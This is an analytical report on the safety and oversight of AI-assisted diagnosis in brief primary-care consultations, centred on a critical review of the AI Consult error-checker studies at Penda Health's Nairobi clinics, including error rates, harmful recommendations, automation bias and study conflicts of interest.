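# Safety and oversight of AI-assisted diagnosis in clinics where doctors have minutes per patient

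## Short consultations and the places where AI enters them

AI-assisted diagnosis is the use of software to help a clinician work out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Researchers have studied such tools, now grouped under the term clinical decision support, since the 1950s. Most current tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can read a clinic's notes or converse with a patient. Developers usually promise that a clinician will review the output. This is easiest where a specialist can spend half an hour on a case. In much of the world, a patient gets a few minutes with a doctor or nurse, who must review the output in that time along with doing everything else.

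### How long a consultation lasts

The usual international figures for consultation length come from *International variations in primary care physician consultation time* (Irving, Neves and colleagues, 2017), which draws on 111 publications covering more than 28 million consultations in 67 countries. Averages ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries, home to about half of the world's population, the latest average was five minutes or less.

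The evidence for both of the famous extremes is weak. Bangladesh's 48 seconds matches a survey from 1994, and later entries for the country, from 2012 and 2015, give 3.8 and 2.0 minutes. Sweden's figure rests on 48 visits in 1992. Some of the less quoted entries are more reliable but no less worrying. Researchers with stopwatches timed 1,135 visits in China and found an average of two minutes, and a 2016 entry for Pakistan, based on 914 visits, gives 1.8 minutes. In Britain, records of more than 13 million consultations show an average of 9.2 minutes.

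Newer figures are higher, but they are not good evidence that consultations have grown longer. *Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) covered studies published since 2017 in 81 countries and reported 13.4 minutes for general practitioners. Across all kinds of health worker, it reported averages of 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones. These income-group averages include specialists, midwives and hospital clinics, and of the 166 studies behind them, 124 come from high-income countries and four from low-income countries.

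Recent measurements in individual clinics resemble the older ones. *Drug use patterns at a Kenyan referral hospital* (2026) reports a mean consultation of 4.26 minutes, ranging from 2.1 to 7.5 minutes. *Contextual analysis of antibiotic prescribing practices for upper respiratory infections and diarrhoea* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 to 250 outpatients a day, at two to three minutes each, from visits to three rural health centres in Punjab, Pakistan.

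### What gets dropped

Irving and colleagues suggest that a consultation shorter than about five minutes may amount to little more than triage and a prescription. In the Punjab centres, for example, several patients were in the consulting room at once. With no examination couch or privacy curtain, doctors relied mostly on what patients told them. They had no treatment guideline to hand and explained little to patients about their illness. Two-thirds of prescriptions contained an antibiotic, and some doctors told Khan and colleagues that they considered over-prescribing safer than under-prescribing.

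Doctors in richer health systems take the same shortcut. In *Primary care practitioners' experiences managing urinary tract infections* (2026), a synthesis of interview studies, clinicians describe starting antibiotics as a quick solution when they have no time for discussion. A Belgian doctor says you cannot spend five or ten minutes of a consultation hoping that a child will urinate.

It is harder to say how much of this longer visits would fix. Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, analysed 8.1 million American visits and compared each doctor's shorter visits with the same doctor's longer ones. Each extra minute was associated with a 0.11 percentage point lower chance of an inappropriate antibiotic prescription for a respiratory infection. At that rate, ten more minutes would lower the share of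 those visits ending in such a prescription by about one point, from 55.7%. The association with other risky prescribing was even smaller, and among older patients, longer visits were associated with very slightly more of it. A Cochrane review of clinical trials, which Irving and colleagues cite, found too little evidence to say whether longer consultations benefit patients.

The American prescribing analysis, however, excluded visits shorter than five minutes, which are the usual kind in a Punjab health centre. An eighteenth minute may well change little. But in a three-minute visit, the doctor skips the physical examination or the question about other medicines, and data on 18-minute visits cannot show what harm this does.

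### Four places where AI enters a visit

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and groups the ways people and AI work together by division of labour: AI that assists or gives a second reading, AI that sorts and routes cases, and AI that proposes something for a human to verify and sign. For short consultations, it is more useful to group them by when the AI's output arrives, because timing largely determines who sees the output first and who can still stop a mistake.

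Before the visit, an intake chatbot questions the patient on a phone or a waiting-room screen, usually with no clinician watching, and summarises the answers for the doctor. The patient can catch an error if the program displays its summary and the patient understands it, and the doctor can catch one by asking again. Neither can easily notice that the program left out a question. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe a cautious test of this with AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system from Google. A hundred urgent-care patients, none of them emergencies, talked to it days before their appointments. A physician supervised and could halt the conversation, but a clinic with eighty people waiting has no physician to spare for this.

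Some software suggests diagnoses or treatments during the visit. The clinician enters the symptoms and is the first to see the resulting list. The clinician is also the only real check on errors, because the patient rarely sees the screen and nobody else looks unless someone later audits the record. A clinician who reads the list before examining the patient may examine only for what is on it. Forming a diagnosis first, such as pneumonia, lets the clinician compare it with the list.

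With a background checker, the clinician decides first and the AI reviews the decision. The clinician enters the history, diagnosis and prescription into the electronic medical record, the software that holds a clinic's notes and orders, and the checker flags entries that look wrong. A system in Nairobi primary care clinics works this way. The clinician sees the output before it can affect the patient and can override it (decide not to follow it). Because the clinician has already recorded a judgement, bad advice can do harm only if it leads the clinician to change that judgement. If the checker misses a mistake, the visit should end as it would have without the software, provided that the clinician has not grown less careful because the software is there.

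When sign-off happens after the visit, the software drafts a diagnosis and plan, often while a medical assistant sits with the patient. The assistant may see the draft before the doctor does. A doctor who did not conduct the consultation then approves or changes it. The doctor has the formal power to stop anything, but works from a record that the software helped to write and will not see symptoms missing from that record. If the patient has already gone home with a prescription, someone has to find them to stop an error.

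Little of the research concerns these arrangements in clinics with the shortest consultations. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, much of it reading scans and other images. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings. Every study in that review came from a high-income country, and 91% came from secondary or tertiary care.

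### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s distinguished two errors that result from it, and medicine has adopted their terms. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the software proposes twice the right dose for a child and the clinician prescribes it. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when no allergy warning appears and so the clinician does not ask about allergies.

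Any of the four arrangements can produce either error, but probably not equally often. A suggested diagnosis or drafted plan is more likely to lead to errors of commission, because accepting it is the quickest way to finish the visit. Errors of omission are the larger worry with a background checker or an intake summary. They are also harder for a reviewer to catch, because a missing warning looks exactly like a clean record, whereas a wrong suggestion is there to disagree with.

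Only 57 of the 140 studies in the Strong review measured clinicians' trust in the software, and 41 of those relied mainly on clinicians' own ratings, which do not show whether they checked its output. Adding explanations to the output gives clinicians more to read and does not reliably help. Among 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

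### The arithmetic of time and harm

A clinician who sees 80 patients in a five-hour session has an average of 3.75 minutes for each. Reading AI output for 30 seconds would take 13% of that time. It would take between 17% and 25% of the two-to-three-minute visits in rural Punjab, but under 3% of a visit in the American sample of Neprash and colleagues, where the median doctor averaged 18.9 minutes.

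Over the session, those half-minutes add up to 40 minutes. The clinician can finish 40 minutes late, see nine or ten fewer patients, or spend less time on the history, the examination and the explanation. Thirty seconds is enough to read perhaps a hundred words, but checking them, by asking the patient another question or looking up a dose, takes more time.

Software can also save time. A good intake summary may save more than 30 seconds of questioning, and a background checker that interrupts one visit in five for 30 seconds adds an average of only six seconds per visit. Susanto and colleagues call time arguably the scarcest resource in such settings. They note that current assistive tools require clinicians to review, verify and then approve or reject each recommendation, and they want evaluators to measure that burden.

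Whether a system helps or harms on balance depends on four quantities:

net change in harmful errors per visit = h × a − r × c

Here h is the share of visits in which the system gives harmful advice, and a is the share of that advice that clinicians follow. Their product is the harm that the system adds. The share of visits in which the clinician makes a harmful error unaided is r, and c is the share of those errors that are corrected because of the system. A negative result means fewer harmful errors than before.

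As an invented example, suppose the system gives harmful advice in 5% of visits and clinicians follow half of it. Clinicians also make harmful errors of their own in 10% of visits, and the system gets 30% of those corrected. The net change in harmful errors is 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.3 = −0.005, or five fewer per thousand visits. If tired clinicians follow 70% of the harmful advice, with the same software and all other figures unchanged, the result is +0.005, or five more per thousand. The break-even point is a = 0.6, where clinicians follow 60% of the harmful advice.

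Clinician review therefore matters mainly for its effect on a, but it also affects c. A clinician who dismisses all the AI's advice unread reduces both to zero, and the clinic gains nothing from the AI. Useful review means rejecting the bad advice and still taking the good, which takes more time than accepting or dismissing everything.

The formula is deliberately crude. It treats all harmful errors as equally bad and assumes that a clinician who follows harmful advice would otherwise have decided correctly. It also holds r fixed, an assumption that errors of omission violate. If clinicians in the first example become slightly less careful and their own error rate rises from 10% to 11%, the system still corrects 30% of those errors, but total errors are two per thousand higher than before the software was introduced.

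### Why accuracy against doctors does not settle the matter

The figure that makes headlines is usually how often an AI system names the right diagnosis compared with doctors, which is not one of these four quantities. Recent results on that measure are strong. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models in several experiments, one of which used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston teaching hospital. The o1 model and two senior physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points: triage on arrival, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other senior physicians graded the lists without knowing whether each came from the model or a doctor, and mostly could not guess.

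At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. With 76 patients, its lead over the better doctor was nine cases. By admission, when the record held more information, the model reached 81.6% and the better doctor 78.9%. A 2024 preprint of the study was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the word "superhuman" no longer appears in the published title or abstract.

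*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, first released by Microsoft researchers in 2025, tested AI in a way closer to how a doctor works. Each of 304 published hospital cases became a simulation that opens with a short description and reveals further findings only on request. The best AI configuration solved 85.5% of the cases. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 20%, but they worked without colleagues, reference books or internet search, and the cases were among the hardest in print.

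Clinicians with access to such a model do not perform as well as the model does alone. The *Science* paper reuses results from earlier experiments in which GPT-4, an older model, scored a median of 92% by itself on six diagnostic cases. Doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, and doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%. Access to the model therefore gave doctors little of its advantage, even though they were working on written cases with no patients waiting.

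The input is also a problem. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested the model only on text, without the sight or sound of a patient, and that emergency decisions often depend more on triage and immediate management than on the diagnosis. They call for prospective trials. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, add that the model read triage notes written by clinicians, who had already decided which details mattered.

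An LLM's diagnostic accuracy can depend heavily on how it receives the patient's information. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the prepared text. When participants described the scenario to the model in their own words, the figure fell below 34.5%, and they did no better than participants without AI help. The study used older models, and the participants were not clinicians. However, a simulation of 1,000 headache consultations also suggests that incomplete information is a risk. As the history shrank from complete to one-fifth complete, the rate at which a model flagged cases as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

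In a three-minute consultation, a hurried clinician writes a sparse note, the software works from that note, and the same clinician then has to spot any errors in the output. The software's accuracy on complete cases may not hold for sparse notes, and it is no evidence that the clinician will catch the errors. Trials that would test the whole process are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical LLMs that found only 19 prospective randomised trials using real-world data.

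Early use of AI eye screening in Thailand showed how conditions in busy clinics can disrupt it. Google had built a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. It had performed at specialist level on stored images. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on its use in eleven Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs during crowded diabetes sessions. Rooms were often too bright, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Results were better in a later study at nine Thai primary care sites, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. The system was about 95% accurate among more than 7,000 patients, with retina specialists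 rereading the images as a safety check. Google has since licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India.

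## A background error-checker in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult checks for errors in the background at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and receive more than 1,000 visits a day in total. Clinical officers, who train for three years followed by a supervised internship, see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints.

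### From a button to a background check

Penda's first decision support used decision trees rather than AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisation built trees for some common conditions into its electronic medical record in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, with help from other quality programmes. But the trees didn't cover other conditions, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories and reaching diagnoses.

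In February 2024 Penda added a button to the electronic record that sent the current visit's notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4. The clinician chose the kind of reply: several paragraphs on the whole case, a one-paragraph summary, or treatment guidance for the diagnosis already entered. A fourth option, added in September, gave feedback on the notes themselves. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the system's logs with interviews and discussions involving 42 staff. It found that the share of visits in which clinicians used the button rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. In September 2024 the share ranged from 41% in one clinic to 81% in another, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

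Clinicians mostly liked the button. Thirteen told Obong'o and colleagues that it saved them time looking for a colleague's opinion, though nine thought it could lengthen a consultation. Clinicians also said it had recommended medicines that are not available in Kenya or tests that their clinics do not usually do. In one example, the model mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Replies came late when the internet connection failed.

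The more serious weakness was that clinicians had to decide to ask for help. Some used the button for complicated cases but not for ones that looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask, and Obong'o and colleagues recommend that developers look for alternatives to tools that work only on request. Penda's quality team found a second weakness when it audited 100 of the model's replies. The team rated 85 good or outstanding and none harmful, but in many cases the clinician had not acted on correct advice.

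### What happens during a visit

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit automatically. The clinical officer fills in the record as usual, and when the cursor leaves one of five key fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the record system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the notes are sent without patient identifiers. Identifiers are most likely to get through in free text, so Penda trains clinicians to keep names out of it. Its data team found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes used in the 2025 study.

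GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, processes the notes together with Penda's instructions. These cover the diseases common in Kenya, national guidelines, Penda's protocols, and examples of when to use each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average, while the clinician carries on working.

A green tick means the check raised no concern and the clinician does not need to act. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then keep the decision or change it, and the check runs again after any change.

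In one case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia, and added the anaemia after a red alert showed that the diagnosis did not account for it. In another, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a toddler with diarrhoea and no sign of the parasites it treats, and removed it after a red alert. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an abnormal whoosh in an infant's chest, which a specialist confirmed as a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. The model works only from text, so she still had to listen to the chest and recognise the sound.

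Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the check at every field solved that, but in testing, acknowledging one red alert set off another check on notes the clinician had not finished, which produced another red alert.

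Penda also had to decide how much to flag. It set missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, but had to relax its standard for the patient history because clinicians normally write down far less than the alerts required. The green tick confirms that the check has run, because clinicians in early tests sat waiting in case an alert was coming. A busy clinician could easily take the tick as approval.

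### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of its 15 Nairobi County clinics. After some left before the start, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", making the same checks and storing the results without showing them to the clinician. February was an induction period, and the main comparison began on 1 March.

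The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The difference seems to come from swapped digits in the number of visits in the AI group, which is 20,589 in the paper and 20,859 according to OpenAI.

A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study concerned AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates in the main results below are approximate because the paper shows them only in a chart. They are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its figures for visits per error avoided.

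| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without and with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 28% and 19% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 35% and 31% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 35% and 29% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 57% and 49% | 13.9 |

Korom and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for differences between clinics and for the tendency of one clinician's visits to resemble each other. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors barely changed, but the reduction in test-related errors was no longer statistically significant.

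The treatment error rate of around half reflects a strict standard. Any antibiotic that the notes did not justify counted as an error, as did any drug that might cause minor and unnecessary harm. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. The same standard applied to both groups, so its strictness does not undermine the comparison.

The detailed results are more mixed than the headline. Raters found a probably wrong main diagnosis in 23.2% of visits with AI Consult and 26.5% without it, and an inappropriate medicine in 52.3% and 59.4%. But they found wrong doses (14.1% and 13.7%) and failures to escalate care for a patient who needed it (10.7% and 11.1%) about equally often in both groups, and these are among the errors most likely to hurt someone. The tool also did not reduce the share of visits with a missing additional diagnosis (27.0% and 26.7%). The case of the child with anaemia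 involved that kind of error, so it shows what AI Consult can do but not its average effect.

The raters saw the records but not the alerts, so the study measures the net change in errors. It cannot separate the errors that AI Consult corrected from any that clinicians made by following bad advice.

The colours were informative for treatment and diagnosis, but not for tests. Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the last check on treatment was red, compared with 33.6% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%. Green is therefore a weak reassurance, because a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error by the raters' standard. The study did not measure how often the tick led to errors of omission.

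Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The gap was widest in visits with the most checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts. The 3.4-minute difference is longer than an entire visit in the rural Punjab health centres. The study does not show what clinicians would do with a red pop-up if they had no extra time.

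### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

At first, showing clinicians the alerts hardly changed what they did. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the final check in at least one category was still red. It did this both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those in shadow mode, who did not. At the start, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red.

Penda's staff sat with clinicians at work and found that simultaneous requests were slowing the system, so its feedback came too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code to fix this. Some clinicians tended to fill in the record after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, and Penda coached them to write as they went. OpenAI adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

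From March, Penda actively promoted the tool. It chose a respected clinician in each clinic as a peer champion to coach colleagues, used real cases in training sessions, and praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. It also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

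One in five visits still ended with an unresolved red alert. By the end of the study, about 35% of visits in the AI group had a red alert on the first check. If the unresolved alerts were mostly from these visits, more than half of the visits that started with a red alert also ended with one.

The effect on care was much smaller before the campaign. During the induction period, treatment errors were 4.3% lower and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower in the AI group, and both results were compatible with no effect. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment. They are probably right that coaching mattered, but by March the software was also faster and more reliable, clinicians had had a month of practice, and no group received the repaired tool without the campaign.

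Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts may discourage justified overrides, an effect the paper does not measure. A justified override raises a clinician's left-in-red rate as much as a careless one does. Raters found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the treatment check ended in red, so many of those overrides may have been reasonable. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep tablets down. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians in the AI group were leaving no visits in red. Some may have become very good at resolving real problems, but others may have learned that it is easier to clear an alert than to override it, which can lead to errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice.

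When Penda surveyed the AI group, 36 of the 57 clinicians replied. All 36 said that AI Consult improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Their comments were more critical than their ratings, and mentioned too many prompts, recommendations that changed during the visit, and guidance that did not match Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attack. One wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead."

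### Whether clinicians learned from the alerts

Korom and colleagues claim that AI Consult teaches clinicians, which would make it more useful than a checker that only catches their mistakes. They cite the share of visits in which the first check in any category came back red, before the clinician had a chance to respond. Over the study, that share fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group.

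The comparison with shadow mode makes this better evidence than a before-and-after figure, because a change in the mix of patients, or in Penda's instructions to the model, should have affected both groups. There was a similar decline in the history checks alone. These come first in a visit, which suggests that the overall decline was not merely the result of alerts about the history leading to better treatment entries later in the same visit.

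Clinicians learned to trigger fewer red alerts, but it is less certain that they became better clinicians. AI Consult checks what they write, so they could avoid some alerts by writing more. The median note in the AI group grew from about 500 to 600 characters, though it also grew in the other group, from about 400 to 490. The fall of 10 to 15 percentage points in red alerts on first treatment entries is harder to attribute to longer notes, and the blinded raters also found fewer inappropriate medicines, so some real change in prescribing seems likely. But the AI group had coaching, training cases and personal scores as well as the alerts, and any of these could have produced the change.

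The paper estimates that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients. That estimate counts each red alert as an error, but the raters' scores do not support doing so.

A direct test would be to switch the tool off for clinicians who had used it for months and compare their error rates with those of colleagues who had never had it. The first group would have learned something lasting if they still made fewer errors, and would have come to depend on the software if they made more. Neither Penda nor OpenAI reports such a test, and Obong’o and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied what happens to care when a clinic withdraws decision support.

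### Two deaths

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report when a patient is harmed or narrowly avoids harm. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other group. Two of the 12 reports were about patients who died.

One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. The software was running in shadow mode, so the clinician could not see its several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Penda reviewed the software's output when a patient suffered an adverse event, and by then it was too late to help this patient.

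The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have access. AI Consult produced several red alerts with recommendations to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the induction period, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen and the system did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them.

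The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinician had used AI Consult correctly. For the infant, that wording places too much responsibility on the clinician, since the alert may never have appeared on the screen. The judgement was also made in hindsight, and even with a correct alert, oxygen or a referral might not have saved the patient. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions the 12 reports and says that heeding the tool might have prevented harm in several cases, but does not mention the deaths.

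In three other reports from the AI group, the tool missed the problem. It did not flag a medicine unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, a mistaken diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, or a positive test for a stomach infection.

Korom and colleagues say that the tool's advice did not create a new risk in any of the reports. That is somewhat reassuring, but staff file a report only when they notice something, and 12 reports in ten weeks cannot represent all the harm in clinics where raters found treatment errors in about half of visits. The three misses count as harmless only if the clinicians would have missed the same things without the tool.

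### Who judged the tool, and from what

Of the paper's 18 authors, 17 work for Penda or OpenAI, and the other works for Nairobi County. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* noted that the paper was a preprint that had not completed peer review. Some of the outside praise also came from people who had been involved. Time quoted Harvard professor Isaac Kohane, whom the team thanks in the paper for his feedback as a reviewer, on the importance of testing the tool on thousands of real patients. None of this makes the result wrong, and the team assigned clinicians at random, blinded the raters, and published its analysis code, though not the patient data.

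The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians did not know which group a visit came from, so their disagreement mostly adds noise.

Rating care from written notes is a deeper problem, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. If clinicians in both groups examined a child's chest, but only those prompted by the software recorded it, raters would see an improvement in care where there was none. History errors fell the most, and fuller notes help most in that category. When the team replaced the physician raters with two OpenAI models, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose from 12.7% to 21.5% with GPT-4.1 and 19.1% with o3. The team acknowledges that this may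 be an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Prescriptions are better evidence than notes because they record what the clinician decided to do, and they showed a smaller but still clear improvement.

Another bias may instead have made the measured difference smaller than the true one. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, and one reported that colleagues without it had also started writing better notes.

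The study found no clear benefit to patients. Among those who answered when Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and according to the paper, the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. More than 60% of patients did not answer. Return visits were about equally common in both groups.

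How patients feel after a week may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come expecting a prescription and got one. A later randomised trial at Penda instead measured treatment failure within 14 days. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the trial found treatment failure in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without, not a significant difference.

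## Independent checks of the Nairobi system

Researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI have led two further studies of AI Consult. The first, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, is an audit of patient records from 2024. The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reports the randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days. Ambrose Agweyu of the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme in Nairobi and Bilal Mateen of PATH, a global health non-profit, co-authored both studies.

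The studies are more independent than the 2025 one, but not fully independent. Three of the trial's 15 authors work for Penda, and two of them hold stock options in the company. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development but, according to Agweyu and colleagues, had no role in the trial. For the audit, Penda recruited the doctors who reviewed the records, and its own quality team checked whether patients had been harmed.

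### The audit of 2024 records

The audit covers the older version of AI Consult, which ran only when a clinician pressed a button. From July to September 2024, clinicians pressed it in 36,670 of 78,366 visits. The audit team randomly sampled visits in which clinicians had asked for the longest kind of reply, and analysed 1,469 of them.

Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed the records, and most records had only one reviewer. Reviewers compared the notes the clinician wrote before pressing the button, GPT-4o's reply, and the final notes. They attributed a change to the tool only if it matched something specific in the reply.

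Reviewers saw a safety concern in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits (37%), most often because the clinician had chosen an unsuitable medicine or left out a diagnosis they should have considered. In 137 of these visits, the reviewers judged that the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

GPT-4o's replies were mostly sound, and 99% agreed with local guidelines. Reviewers found hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 replies (3.4%). Some came from misread abbreviations, such as "FGC", which clinicians use for "fair general condition" but GPT-4o interpreted as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

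Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%), more often than hallucinations, and classed 37 as major safety concerns. Nearly half of the 115 involved an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians disregarded the harmful advice in 48 visits, but at least part of it appeared in the final notes for the other 67.

In 118 visits, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk already in their notes. Clinicians also made useful additions. For example, one had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose, although her blood test suggested anaemia, and added anaemia after reading the tool's reply. In 917 visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool.

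The audit's abstract wrongly describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 visits, and gives these as 12.1% of the cases that clinicians amended. Clinicians amended 552 records, and 118 is 21.4% of that. The full text has the correct figures. Clinicians fully removed the risk in 67 visits (12.1% of 552) and partly removed it in 51. By coincidence, 67 is also the number of visits in which harmful advice reached the final notes.

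| | In full | In part | Total | Share of 1,469 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice in the final notes | 25 | 42 | 67 | 4.6% |
| Existing risk removed after advice | 67 | 51 | 118 | 8.0% |

### Whether the tool removed more harm than it added

These figures can be used in the formula for net change in harmful errors. GPT-4o gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits (h) and clinicians followed 58% of it (a), which adds harm in 4.6% of visits. Clinicians' own notes contained a risk in 37% of visits (r), and the tool led them to remove or reduce 22% of those risks (c), which removes or reduces harm in 8.0% of visits. The difference is 51 visits in 1,469, a net reduction of about 35 per thousand. Counting only advice that clinicians followed in full and risks that they removed in full gives a net reduction of about 29 per thousand.

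This count gives every error the same weight. The apparent benefit would disappear if the harmful advice that clinicians followed was on average 1.8 times as dangerous as the risks they removed. A few serious cases could raise the average that much. In one visit, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and GPT-4o's reply did not mention a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, and missing one would do more harm than giving many patients unnecessary cough medicine.

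The count of harmful advice may also be too high. When the team reviewed the 37 major cases again, it found that many were matters of judgement, and one reviewer had contributed ten of them. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. In the formula, this counts as an error the tool failed to correct, and it adds no new harm unless the endorsement stopped the clinician from reconsidering.

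The audit had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 118 improvements clinicians would have made anyway, for instance when a test result came back. Clinicians also chose when to press the button, and may have used it more for difficult cases, where both mistakes and improvements were more likely.

Penda's quality team searched follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient harmed as a result. This can rule out frequent serious harm but not occasional cases, because clinicians followed such advice in only 67 visits and incident reports depend on staff noticing a problem.

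### Good advice unused, bad advice followed

In the audit, clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice (58%) than helpful advice (22%). Helpful advice reduced a risk in 118 visits, and clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful advice in another 362. Simply dividing 118 by the total of 480 gives a rate nearer 25% for helpful advice.

The audit team suspects that clinicians had lost trust in the tool because it made irrelevant suggestions, such as tests that the clinics could not do. That could explain why they ignored so much good advice, but not why they followed most of the bad advice, since distrust should make them less likely to follow either.

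Clinicians may have followed harmful advice partly because doing so took little effort. Of the records that clinicians amended, 79% had a change to the treatment plan, but only 24% had a change to the history or examination and 18% to the tests. Adding a medicine takes seconds, while re-examining the patient or ordering another test takes minutes, and harmful advice was most often about medicines. Some clinicians may also have left the notes unchanged out of inertia. When GPT-4o endorsed a mistake already in the notes, a clinician who did nothing would seem to have followed the advice.

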